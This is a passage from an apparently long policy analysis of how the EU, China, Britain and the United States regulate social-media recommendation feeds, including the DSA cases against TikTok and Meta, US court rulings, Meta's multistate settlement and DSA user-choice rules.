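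Risk assessments have to cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and harm to health, minors and well-being. The company first judges these risks itself. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment. TikTok acknowledged that watching many similar videos can harm people even if each video follows its rules. But it grouped this danger with several others, including risky challenges and contact between users, and rated the whole group "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them, so nobody outside TikTok can work out how it rated repetition alone.

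TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, meant to avoid recommending similar videos in a row. The assessment doesn't specify how many similar videos TikTok considers too many. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos TikTok leaves up, so removals can't show whether dispersion works.

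A direct test would compare users who have the safeguard with users who don't. TikTok has run at least one experiment that could have done this. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal review of the death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

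The DSA also requires a compliance department that is independent of the teams running the service. Its head reports directly to the company's board, which must review at least once a year how the company handles these risks. In 2020 Facebook's civic integrity team needed approval from the public policy department, so reporting directly to the board gives the compliance head more authority than that team had. But compliance officers can only advise and monitor, and the DSA doesn't let them stop the launch of a ranking change.

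The company chooses and pays its own auditor, which is a familiar weakness of audits. The public also may not see the company's risk assessment until three months after the company receives the audit.

Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data that they need to study these risks, which could fill some of the gaps. Such a request might cover the production settings and logs that Bekavac and Mayer wanted from X. A company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, for instance because it would expose trade secrets. Ehlen, Riede and McHugh, lawyers at Freshfields, expect data requests to create further difficulties for companies and regulators.

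### Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission enforces these duties for the largest services. When it thinks a company has broken them, it first issues preliminary findings that set out its case. The company can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion. The Commission can issue a final decision and a fine only after these steps. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings on the design of feeds, and by early December it had not reached a final decision on any of them.

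| Date | Service | Design at issue | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Switch off infinite scroll over time; add effective breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender system |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same features | Switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks; make recommendations less engagement-oriented |
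| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos | Rely more on what users say they want; stop using viewing time as a signal; make controls easier to find and use; test the algorithm regularly |

The first two cases rest on similar evidence. For TikTok, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the company's risk assessments, internal data and replies to questions, along with published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the same types of evidence for Meta. The Commission says both companies ignored information about how long minors use their apps at night and offered screen-time tools that are easy to dismiss.

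The November case deals more with the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators studied about 20,000 videos and consulted psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

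The Commission's explanation is that TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something, as Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes from the full press release. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a feed gives 0.02 points for each predicted second of viewing, 1 for a like and −4 for "not interested". A girl tends to watch weight-loss videos to the end, though she doesn't want them:

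| | Weight-loss video | Cookery video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "not interested" | 0.05, later 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Score before she presses the button | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Score after she presses it | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Score after she presses it, without viewing time | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Pressing the button doubles the predicted chance that she will reject the next weight-loss video, but that video still ranks first because she is likely to watch it. When the system stops counting viewing time, the cookery video ranks first. Even then, a user who likes every weight-loss video would still get more of them.

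Outsiders can't easily judge the strength of the November evidence because officials keep their testing methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them. The officials told reporters that they didn't need the exact algorithm. Such tests can show that TikTok keeps recommending similar videos. It is harder to show that those videos made anyone ill, but the Commission doesn't have to prove this for a particular user. It has to show that TikTok assessed the risk poorly or did too little about it, which is easier to prove than the motives that outside auditors try to infer.

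TikTok rejects both sets of findings. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It says the November findings distort how its platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day (Braim, 2026, *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive' features*). Both companies point to existing tools, but the Commission objects that such tools change too little. The companies would do better to publish figures on how use changes when people turn them on.

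### Fines and final decisions

The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that could exceed $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue (Hajdari, 2026, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*). TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, don't publish their global revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group, 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

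Even fines this large might cost a company less than changing its feed. If a less engaging feed cost Meta 2% of its revenue every year, the losses would take three years to equal the maximum fine. The DSA therefore also allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as a company defies a decision. In this example, the maximum periodic penalty would cost Meta more than twice as much as complying.

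The Commission has issued two fines under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025 and €200 million against the Chinese shopping service Temu in May 2026. X's fine concerned its paid checkmark, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Neither fine settles whether the Commission can make a social network change what its feed promotes. The X decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings and the Temu decision about ten, so a final decision on TikTok's feed may not come until 2027, and TikTok could then challenge it in court.

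Cases can also end without a fine. According to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and closed the part on advertising transparency in December 2025, after TikTok made binding commitments. A separate inquiry into whether Facebook and Instagram also draw minors into rabbit holes remains open.

In two other preliminary findings of 2026, the European Commission asked for more specific interventions. In July it said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through its main feed, a rule-level intervention that would change the feed's design. On 3 December it asked Meta to give human reviewers enough training and resources to recognise scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Meta finding concerns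 fraud, not the ranking of posts.

Campaigners want explicit rules in place of case-by-case enforcement. Dittmer (2026) argues for such rules in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, citing two Amnesty International studies that documented how TikTok's feed can draw children interested in mental health towards depressive and suicidal videos. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision. The word "solely" will matter, because an operator could argue that adding one survey question to its formula is enough to comply.

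### Why the AI Act and data-protection law reach few feeds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sounds more like human oversight in the ordinary sense, because it requires that people be able to understand a system's output, override it and stop the system. But it applies only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mostly by their purpose, such as hiring, grading exams, assessing credit or policing. Ranking posts in a social feed isn't on the list. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social networks, but negotiators left them out of the final law.

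A few recommender systems do qualify, including those that target job advertisements and those intended to influence how people vote. The second category wouldn't normally cover a feed like X's in 2023, which moved some users' opinions to the right, unless someone could show that X intended it to affect votes.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Where the law permits such decisions, people can usually demand that a human reconsider them. A personalised feed is automated and uses personal data, but Article 22 covers only decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, such as refusing a loan. Ranking one everyday post above another doesn't meet that test, and the rule isn't designed for harm that builds up over thousands of small placements.

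Article 22 of the GDPR can protect people who post. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled against X, which had automatically made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, harder to find. The court held that the restriction significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for his work. Article 22 applies much more easily to a decision about one account than to the order of a feed.

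Under both laws, the test is whether a single decision is serious enough to deserve a person's attention. The recommender systems of dominant social networks get their influence from the number of people they reach. *Regulating high-reach AI* calls these systems "high-reach", which describes the problem better, and the DSA is the EU law that regulates them on that basis.

### China's duty to intervene

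China has required operators to set up mechanisms for manual intervention since 1 March 2022, when its *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The requirement is in Article 11, which also obliges operators to give prominence to information that fits "mainstream values" on opening screens, trending lists, selected topics and pop-up windows. Under Article 6, operators should also spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting material that suits the Communist Party.

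Several other provisions resemble European ones. Operators must publish the basic principles of their algorithms, assess them regularly and avoid designs that addict users. Article 12 encourages them to break up runs of similar content, as TikTok's dispersion models are supposed to do. Operators whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the government and submit a self-assessment. In August 2022 the regulator published short descriptions of 30 registered algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The descriptions gave each algorithm's general purpose and method but not its weights.

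China has enforced its rules mostly through campaigns. From November 2024 to February 2025, Chinese regulators told companies to fix feeds that kept users hooked with very similar content, rigged trending lists, unfair prices, and delivery schedules that endangered riders. European officials said that, to their knowledge, their November 2026 action against TikTok was the first of its kind in the world. The Chinese campaign had already targeted repetitive feeds, but it produced no public case against an individual company's recommender system.

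The regulator's actions against named companies show its priorities more clearly. In September 2025 it disciplined the social networks Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou over their trending lists, complaining of too many entries about celebrities' private lives. It summoned the companies, gave them a deadline to correct the problem and ordered them to deal strictly with the people responsible. Trending lists are a practical target because staff can check fifty topics that everyone sees, but not hundreds of millions of personal feeds.

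The 2022 rules set fines of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) for many breaches, but the state's power over companies doesn't depend on these fines. In 2018 regulators permanently closed a popular joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance. The company's founder publicly apologised for content that clashed with "core socialist values" and promised to increase the number of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Companies that remember this will probably obey a summons even if the fine is small. Official notices give results without the evidence, so they don't show how often staff intervene or how much the campaigns changed people's feeds.

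### Britain's proposal on public-service news

The British government is considering a much narrower duty to promote particular sources. Under its 2026 proposal, YouTube and TikTok would have to make news from the BBC, ITV and other public-service broadcasters easier to find, especially during elections, natural disasters and other major events. *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026) reports that YouTube emailed creators to warn that it might have to promote certain broadcasters over other videos, regardless of what viewers were likely to watch. The company argued that creators would lose reach and that its homepage would feel less personal. The government asked for comments until 31 August before deciding whether to go ahead.

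British law already gives these broadcasters good positions in television channel guides. Extending this to a feed is harder because a feed, unlike a channel guide, differs from user to user. YouTube could reserve a row on the homepage for news during a flood, which would take little exposure from other creators. Or it could add a bonus to the score of every BBC video year-round, which would push other videos down in many more places. YouTube has a commercial interest in describing the second version, but it is right that any place given to a broadcaster is taken from someone else.

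The German homepage experiment gives the government some support, because editors did better than the algorithm on days of surprising news. But those editors were picking individual stories for their own readers, whereas a legal preference for a few broadcasters would apply even when an independent reporter had the better account.

### Does control pass to the state?

A government that can order changes to a ranking gains some of the operator's power over what people see. Users may not notice such a change, whether the government or the operator ordered it. American politicians object that the DSA gives government this power. According to HIIG, a German institute for internet research, US Vice President JD Vance warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, and members of Congress have since called the law a "foreign censorship threat".

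The charge fits China's rules well, because they specify which values companies must promote, and the regulator decides what complies. The case against the DSA is weaker. Commission officials stress that the TikTok investigation isn't about removing videos, and the DSA requires companies to consider freedom of expression when they assess and reduce risks. But the Commission still judges content to some extent, because it treats repeated videos about sadness or dieting as a danger but not repeated videos about football.

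How much control officials gain over which opinions spread depends on the remedy. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, they would gain little, because the change would apply to every video on every subject. An order to show fewer dieting videos would give them more, because they would have to define the category and could later add others. The British proposal is more direct because it favours named organisations. It has two safeguards: anyone can know which broadcasters benefit, and ministers don't choose their stories. However, the BBC isn't completely independent, because it relies on the government for its charter and funding terms.

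Emergencies are the hardest test of oversight, as they were for Facebook in 2020. According to the European Parliament, lawmakers added a crisis mechanism to the DSA after Russia invaded Ukraine. It lets the Commission require large platforms to act against a serious threat to public security or health, but only if the national regulators recommend it first. Each company chooses its own measures, which can last no more than three months unless the Commission extends them. These limits make the mechanism poorly suited to a government that wants to suppress a particular story.

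Companies also have the right to see the evidence against them, reply to it and challenge a final decision in the EU's courts. These rights are less useful before a final decision. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality and function of the preliminary findings against Meta, which the Commission announced along with the changes it wanted. A company facing a fine of billions may make those changes before any judge has seen the case. The Commission, which is a political body, also both investigates and decides the case, and users whose feeds change as a result have no part in the proceedings.

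## How United States courts and officials treat ranking

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what governments may order people and companies to say, and it protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. If a ranking is likewise the operator's own speech, American officials could not copy much of what the EU or China requires. Whether a ranking counts as the operator's speech depends partly on how much people direct it, so the human role in a feed matters more to American courts than to European regulators.

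### Is a ranking the operator's own speech?

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social networks from moderating posts in ways that state politicians considered unfair to conservatives. The Texas law, for example, barred the networks from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Trade groups for the companies challenged both laws as a whole. The Supreme Court's decision on those challenges, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), is the leading case on rankings.

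The justices sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had considered mainly the big feeds and not everything else the laws might cover, such as direct messages. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds like Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. When a company uses its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order, she wrote, it makes "expressive choices", and a state may not override them just to get a better balance of opinions. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown* summarises this as protection for selecting, ordering and ranking other people's content.

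Kagan said the court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to the company's own content standards. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, therefore reads the protection as covering only curation that enforces a company's guidelines. McBrien is a lawyer at EPIC, a privacy group that favours regulation, so he has a reason to prefer the narrow reading, but Kagan's wording supports it. On that reading, Facebook's demotion of likely incitement in 2020 was protected speech. Its decision to count a reaction as worth five likes is harder to classify, because staff chose the number but the weighting promoted any post that provoked reactions, whatever the post said.

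Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion and wrote separately about this uncertainty. In her first example, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. Barrett considered this protected even when the software makes most of the removals unsupervised, because it is applying a choice that people made. A human decision about the rule or the design can therefore be enough, without human review of each post.

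Barrett's second example is an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. In a third, the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool determine what counts as hateful. Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice in such a case, but didn't answer. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar doubt in an opinion that two other justices joined.

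These doubts matter because the majority was small. According to The Nation (2024), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson declined to join Kagan's analysis of how the laws applied to Facebook's feed. That left five votes for it, including Barrett's. The Court could easily rule the other way in a future case about a feed that only predicts engagement.

X's feed contains something like all three of Barrett's examples. A model predicts each user's responses, people at X set the weights, and in the 2025 code Grok labelled posts using terms that the code left undefined. A court would have to decide which of these parts a law affects. McBrien expects companies to bear a substantial burden in showing that choices beyond enforcing their guidelines are expressive. To meet that burden, a company might have to disclose how its staff set weights and goals, which most operators keep secret.

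### Immunity for other people's posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, gives operators a second protection. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user defames her neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue her but generally not Meta.

*Anderson v. TikTok* tested whether this immunity covers recommendations. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people filmed themselves losing consciousness. Her mother sued TikTok, alleging that its main feed, the For You page, had shown Nylah at least one video of the challenge. A trial court dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived part of it.

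The judges reasoned from *Moody*, decided eight weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court had described curating a feed as the company's own expression. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, quotes their conclusion: "it follows that doing so amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too." Section 230 protects a company only when it is sued over another party's speech, so the judges held that TikTok had no immunity for its recommendation.

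The judges reversed the dismissal in part, vacated it in part and returned the case to the trial court, where Nylah's mother would still have to prove her claims against TikTok over Nylah's death, according to Communications Daily's *Third Circuit Finds TikTok Could Be Liable for Algorithmic Feed* (2024). The judges also suggested that their decision might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately, would have narrowed the immunity further. In his view, it does not protect a company that knowingly distributes harmful material.

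Critics of the decision disagree about what is wrong with it. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, thinks it holds the wrong party responsible and in effect repeals Section 230 in that circuit. His objection has some force. Every publisher chooses and arranges material, so if arranging other people's posts makes them the company's own speech, little is left of the immunity Congress wrote for publishing them. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees with the outcome but not the reasoning. He would allow claims about TikTok's own design without first deciding that the design is speech.

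### Why claiming authorship is risky

A company that calls its ranking speech strengthens its First Amendment defence against regulation, but under *Anderson* it weakens its Section 230 defence against lawsuits. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes the two protections as "inversely related". That is a fair account of the Third Circuit's view, but other courts don't have to accept it. The First Amendment test is whether the ranking expresses something, and the Section 230 test is whether a lawsuit treats the company as the publisher of somebody else's material, so a ranking could meet both tests or neither.

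| How a court sees the ranking | A law that orders changes to it | A lawsuit over a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own speech | Must satisfy the First Amendment | No immunity, though the First Amendment may still limit damages |
| Publishing other people's speech | May have to satisfy the First Amendment | Section 230 blocks it |
| Product design with no message | Faces ordinary limits on regulation | May go ahead |

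Other appeals courts have since preferred the second view. In February 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She had argued that Facebook's algorithm helped to radicalise the killer. The judges held that arranging posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 protected Facebook, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. In July 2025 a New York state appeals court voted three to two to dismiss similar claims over the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo. The majority added that if the rankings were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them anyway.

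Companies have come closest to losing in cases based on the third view. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued over features they consider addictive, which they describe as defective design. Meta asked the courts to dismiss the states' case under Section 230. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that it had no jurisdiction to hear Meta's appeal before trial, so the trial went ahead.

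Settlements have kept several of these disputes away from higher courts. In May 2026 Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first school-district case due for a federal trial, which the companies had chosen to go first, according to Tech Oversight Project (2026). The next case, brought by the school district of Tucson, Arizona, is due for trial in January 2027. New Mexico did get a judgment, in which a state judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports. Meta said it would appeal.

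### State limits on feeds for minors

California and New York have tried to regulate personalised feeds directly, through 2024 laws that forbid social networks to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that recommend posts based on data about the user or their device. Minors could still see posts from accounts they follow, or search for a subject. In effect, the laws decide how feeds for minors are designed, regardless of what the posts are about.

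New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025, which also set out how companies should determine users' ages.

Litigation over California's law has gone further. NetChoice, the trade group from the *Moody* case, challenged the law, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left its limits on feeds in place. The judges said that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice could not defeat the limits for every company at once. They blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default, because that rule singled out one kind of content. From 1 January 2027, the statute requires companies to check whether a user is a minor, rather than act only when they know it.

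Companies then began to sue individually. In a November 2025 complaint, Meta (2025) argues that California's restrictions violate the First Amendment, and stresses that billions of people use its services to discuss politics, public health and social issues. This argument relies partly on users' freedom to speak and find information, so it could succeed even if a court shared Barrett's doubts about whether Meta's algorithm expresses anything. But a chronological feed would still carry those discussions, which makes it harder to argue that the restrictions silence anyone. To claim that the ranking itself is speech, Meta would need to show what its staff mean to express through it.

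### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' own case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The states accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data on children under 13. The two sides settled eight days later, the day after the head of Instagram testified. The judge questioned lawyers about the deal at a hearing and approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

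Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in the agreement. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* reports that Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out of both. Published totals differ because some include the Texas deal. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the two agreements together at about $18 billion, with roughly $17 billion from the larger one.

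PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the larger agreement:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Ten conditional instalments | $5.02 billion |
| Settlement of older claims about sharing Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Maximum | $17.21 billion |

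Each guaranteed annual instalment is $1.17 billion, less than Meta earned from advertising in two days of the second quarter of 2026. Meta could pay that and carry on as before, so the required changes to its apps matter more.

A state receives its conditional instalments only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent limits on teenagers' use, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an outside audit. Rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe comparable sums. If this doesn't happen within ten years, Meta keeps the money. The same condition on rivals' limits would tighten Meta's own:

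| Default for users under 18 | From the start | If all three rivals match it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app, two hours in total |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can relax these limits. Messaging and watching videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. When a teenager runs out of time, Meta may not suggest moving to another of its apps. It must also interrupt long sessions, mute most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The Ninth Circuit had stopped California from requiring something similar to the hidden like counts by law.

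One provision directly concerns ranking. By late December 2026, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow or have befriended. It must offer this choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days unless the user turns off the reminders. It may not preselect either option. Parents who supervise an account can choose for their child. If a teenager keeps the usual feed, Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement, but it must maintain and review its existing protections against harmful content. No provision sets the weight of a ranking signal or prohibits using viewing time as one. The European Commission, by contrast, wants Meta to make its recommendations less engagement-oriented.

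An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the auditor's wide access to information, regular reports and right to take concerns to the states. EPIC says the auditing will last five years. Because the settlement is also a court judgment, the states can ask a judge to enforce it.

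Some requirements are easy to test because they come with numbers. Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. If it uses age-checking tools from outside suppliers, those tools may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Meta could therefore meet its target even if one in ten of the older group fell outside the protections. Other requirements leave more to Meta's judgment. If the pauses in long sessions don't work well, for example, Meta can still qualify as presumptively compliant by documenting why it declined to change them.

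### Criticisms of the settlement

EPIC calls the new commitments an improvement but says they leave "the underlying system" largely intact. Meta can still use teenagers' behaviour to work out what keeps them on its apps, and teenagers must still opt in to the chronological feed. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports similar criticism from Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial. He said the agreement lets Meta define harm, and compared the time limit to rationing cigarettes. In PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, he adds that Meta should deal with the effect of what it recommends to teenagers.

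Civil-liberties groups worry instead that the settlement restricts too much. Greene (2026) argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the settlement is bad for all users, especially teenagers. Adults can't avoid its effects, because Meta has to apply age checks to every user in the participating states. If Meta has not assessed a user's age within 14 days of the account being opened, it must treat that user as a teenager.

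Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, also reports that some observers think several of the terms would not survive a First Amendment challenge if a legislature or court had imposed them. The Ninth Circuit's decision on like counts shows that this concern is realistic. Meta is free to give up a right it might have won in court, but users who want the information had no part in the negotiations. Supporters reply that court fights over such laws take years, while this agreement brings changes within months. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that the agreement was "not perfect" but included many protections her group had sought.

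The payments that depend on rivals adopting the same limits raise a separate problem. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, so the limits will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. The argument is reasonable, and it resembles the one about companies that give up engagement ranking while their competitors keep it. But the condition also gives state officials a $5 billion incentive to impose Meta's terms on its competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for such a condition.

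TikTok made its own deal a month later. It will pay Alabama $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. The conditional payment is 61% of the total, compared with 29% in Meta's deal. Some of TikTok's promised changes use the same wording as Meta's, although Keller finds differences between the two sets of terms. Both contracts give officials a financial interest in spreading terms written partly by the company they are supposed to supervise.

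About two months after the Meta deal, nearly all of the attorneys general urged Congress to pass further protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

### TikTok's algorithm under new owners

The federal government has intervened most forcefully in TikTok's case, by changing who controls the ranking. In April 2024 Congress passed the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The government defended the law partly by citing the risk that heating could be used for propaganda. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025 based on the risk to Americans' personal data, and did not decide whether fear of a manipulated ranking would have been enough to justify it.

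After several delays, TikTok announced on 22 January 2026 that a new joint venture had taken over much of the US business. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. Other investors, some with existing stakes in ByteDance, own the rest. Most of the seven directors are American.

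| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Retraining, testing and updating the US recommendation algorithm | The joint venture, using US users' data |
| Hosting the algorithm and the data | Oracle, in its US cloud |
| Setting moderation policy for the United States | The joint venture |
| Advertising, online shopping and marketing | TikTok companies that ByteDance still controls |
| Keeping the US app compatible with TikTok elsewhere | The same ByteDance-controlled companies |

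The algorithm came from ByteDance under what officials had described as a licence. Critics in Congress questioned whether this arrangement complies with the 2024 law, which bars cooperation with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. President Trump had already declared in September 2025 that the plan met the law's conditions.

Retraining gives the joint venture real influence over what the model recommends, but it doesn't show that the new owners have replaced the goals and weights that ByteDance's engineers chose. ByteDance also has an interest in how long Americans watch because it still has a role in advertising. Oracle is in an awkward position too, because it checks the security of a system that it hosts and partly owns. An outside auditor without a stake would be a better check on both companies.

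Within days of the takeover, users complained that videos critical of Trump's immigration enforcement were getting no views, and many suspected the new owners of censorship. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a state review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a US data centre. An outage could have this effect, since a video that the system fails to process gets no views whatever its politics. The complaints are poor evidence of a change in ranking because people who post about politics were watching for one.

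A fair test would compare what identical synthetic accounts received before and after the takeover, using accounts in another country to control for changes in the news. Even this test could not distinguish the effect of a new instruction from the ordinary effect of retraining on American data. Telling them apart would require the joint venture's records of what its engineers changed and when.

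## How much control users have over their own feeds

The joint venture that took over much of TikTok's US business from ByteDance now controls how the app ranks content in the US, but users have no more say in the ranking than before. They could gain a say by turning personalised ranking off, adjusting it with buttons and written requests, using a ranker supplied by someone else, or having an AI agent pick items for them.

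| Control | What a user can change | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Whether predictions about her order the feed | What the feed shows instead |
| Buttons and written requests | Which subjects or styles she sees more or less of | How much her request counts against her behaviour |
| Another ranker | The goal and weights, by choosing someone else's | Which posts the ranker can use and which rules they must follow |
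| Personal agent | Which items reach her, possibly across several services | Whether the agent can get in |

### Europe's option without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling. Profiling means using software to analyse someone's personal data, for instance to predict what they will like. Under Article 27, a service that offers several ways of ordering items must give users direct and easy access to the setting for choosing between them. The law doesn't specify what should replace the personalised feed. TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, while Facebook and Instagram offer a chronological feed.

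The first court ruling on these articles shows how an operator can offer the option and still make it nearly useless. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the case, which the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. The group complained that the chronological feed was hard to find and lacked essential functions. Facebook and Instagram also returned users to the personalised feed when they reopened the app, or even when they moved to another part of it.

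On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled mostly for Bits of Freedom. The DSA doesn't explicitly require a user's choice to persist, but the judges held that moving between sections of an app can't count as a decision to undo it. They added that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". They ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice and make the setting easy to reach.

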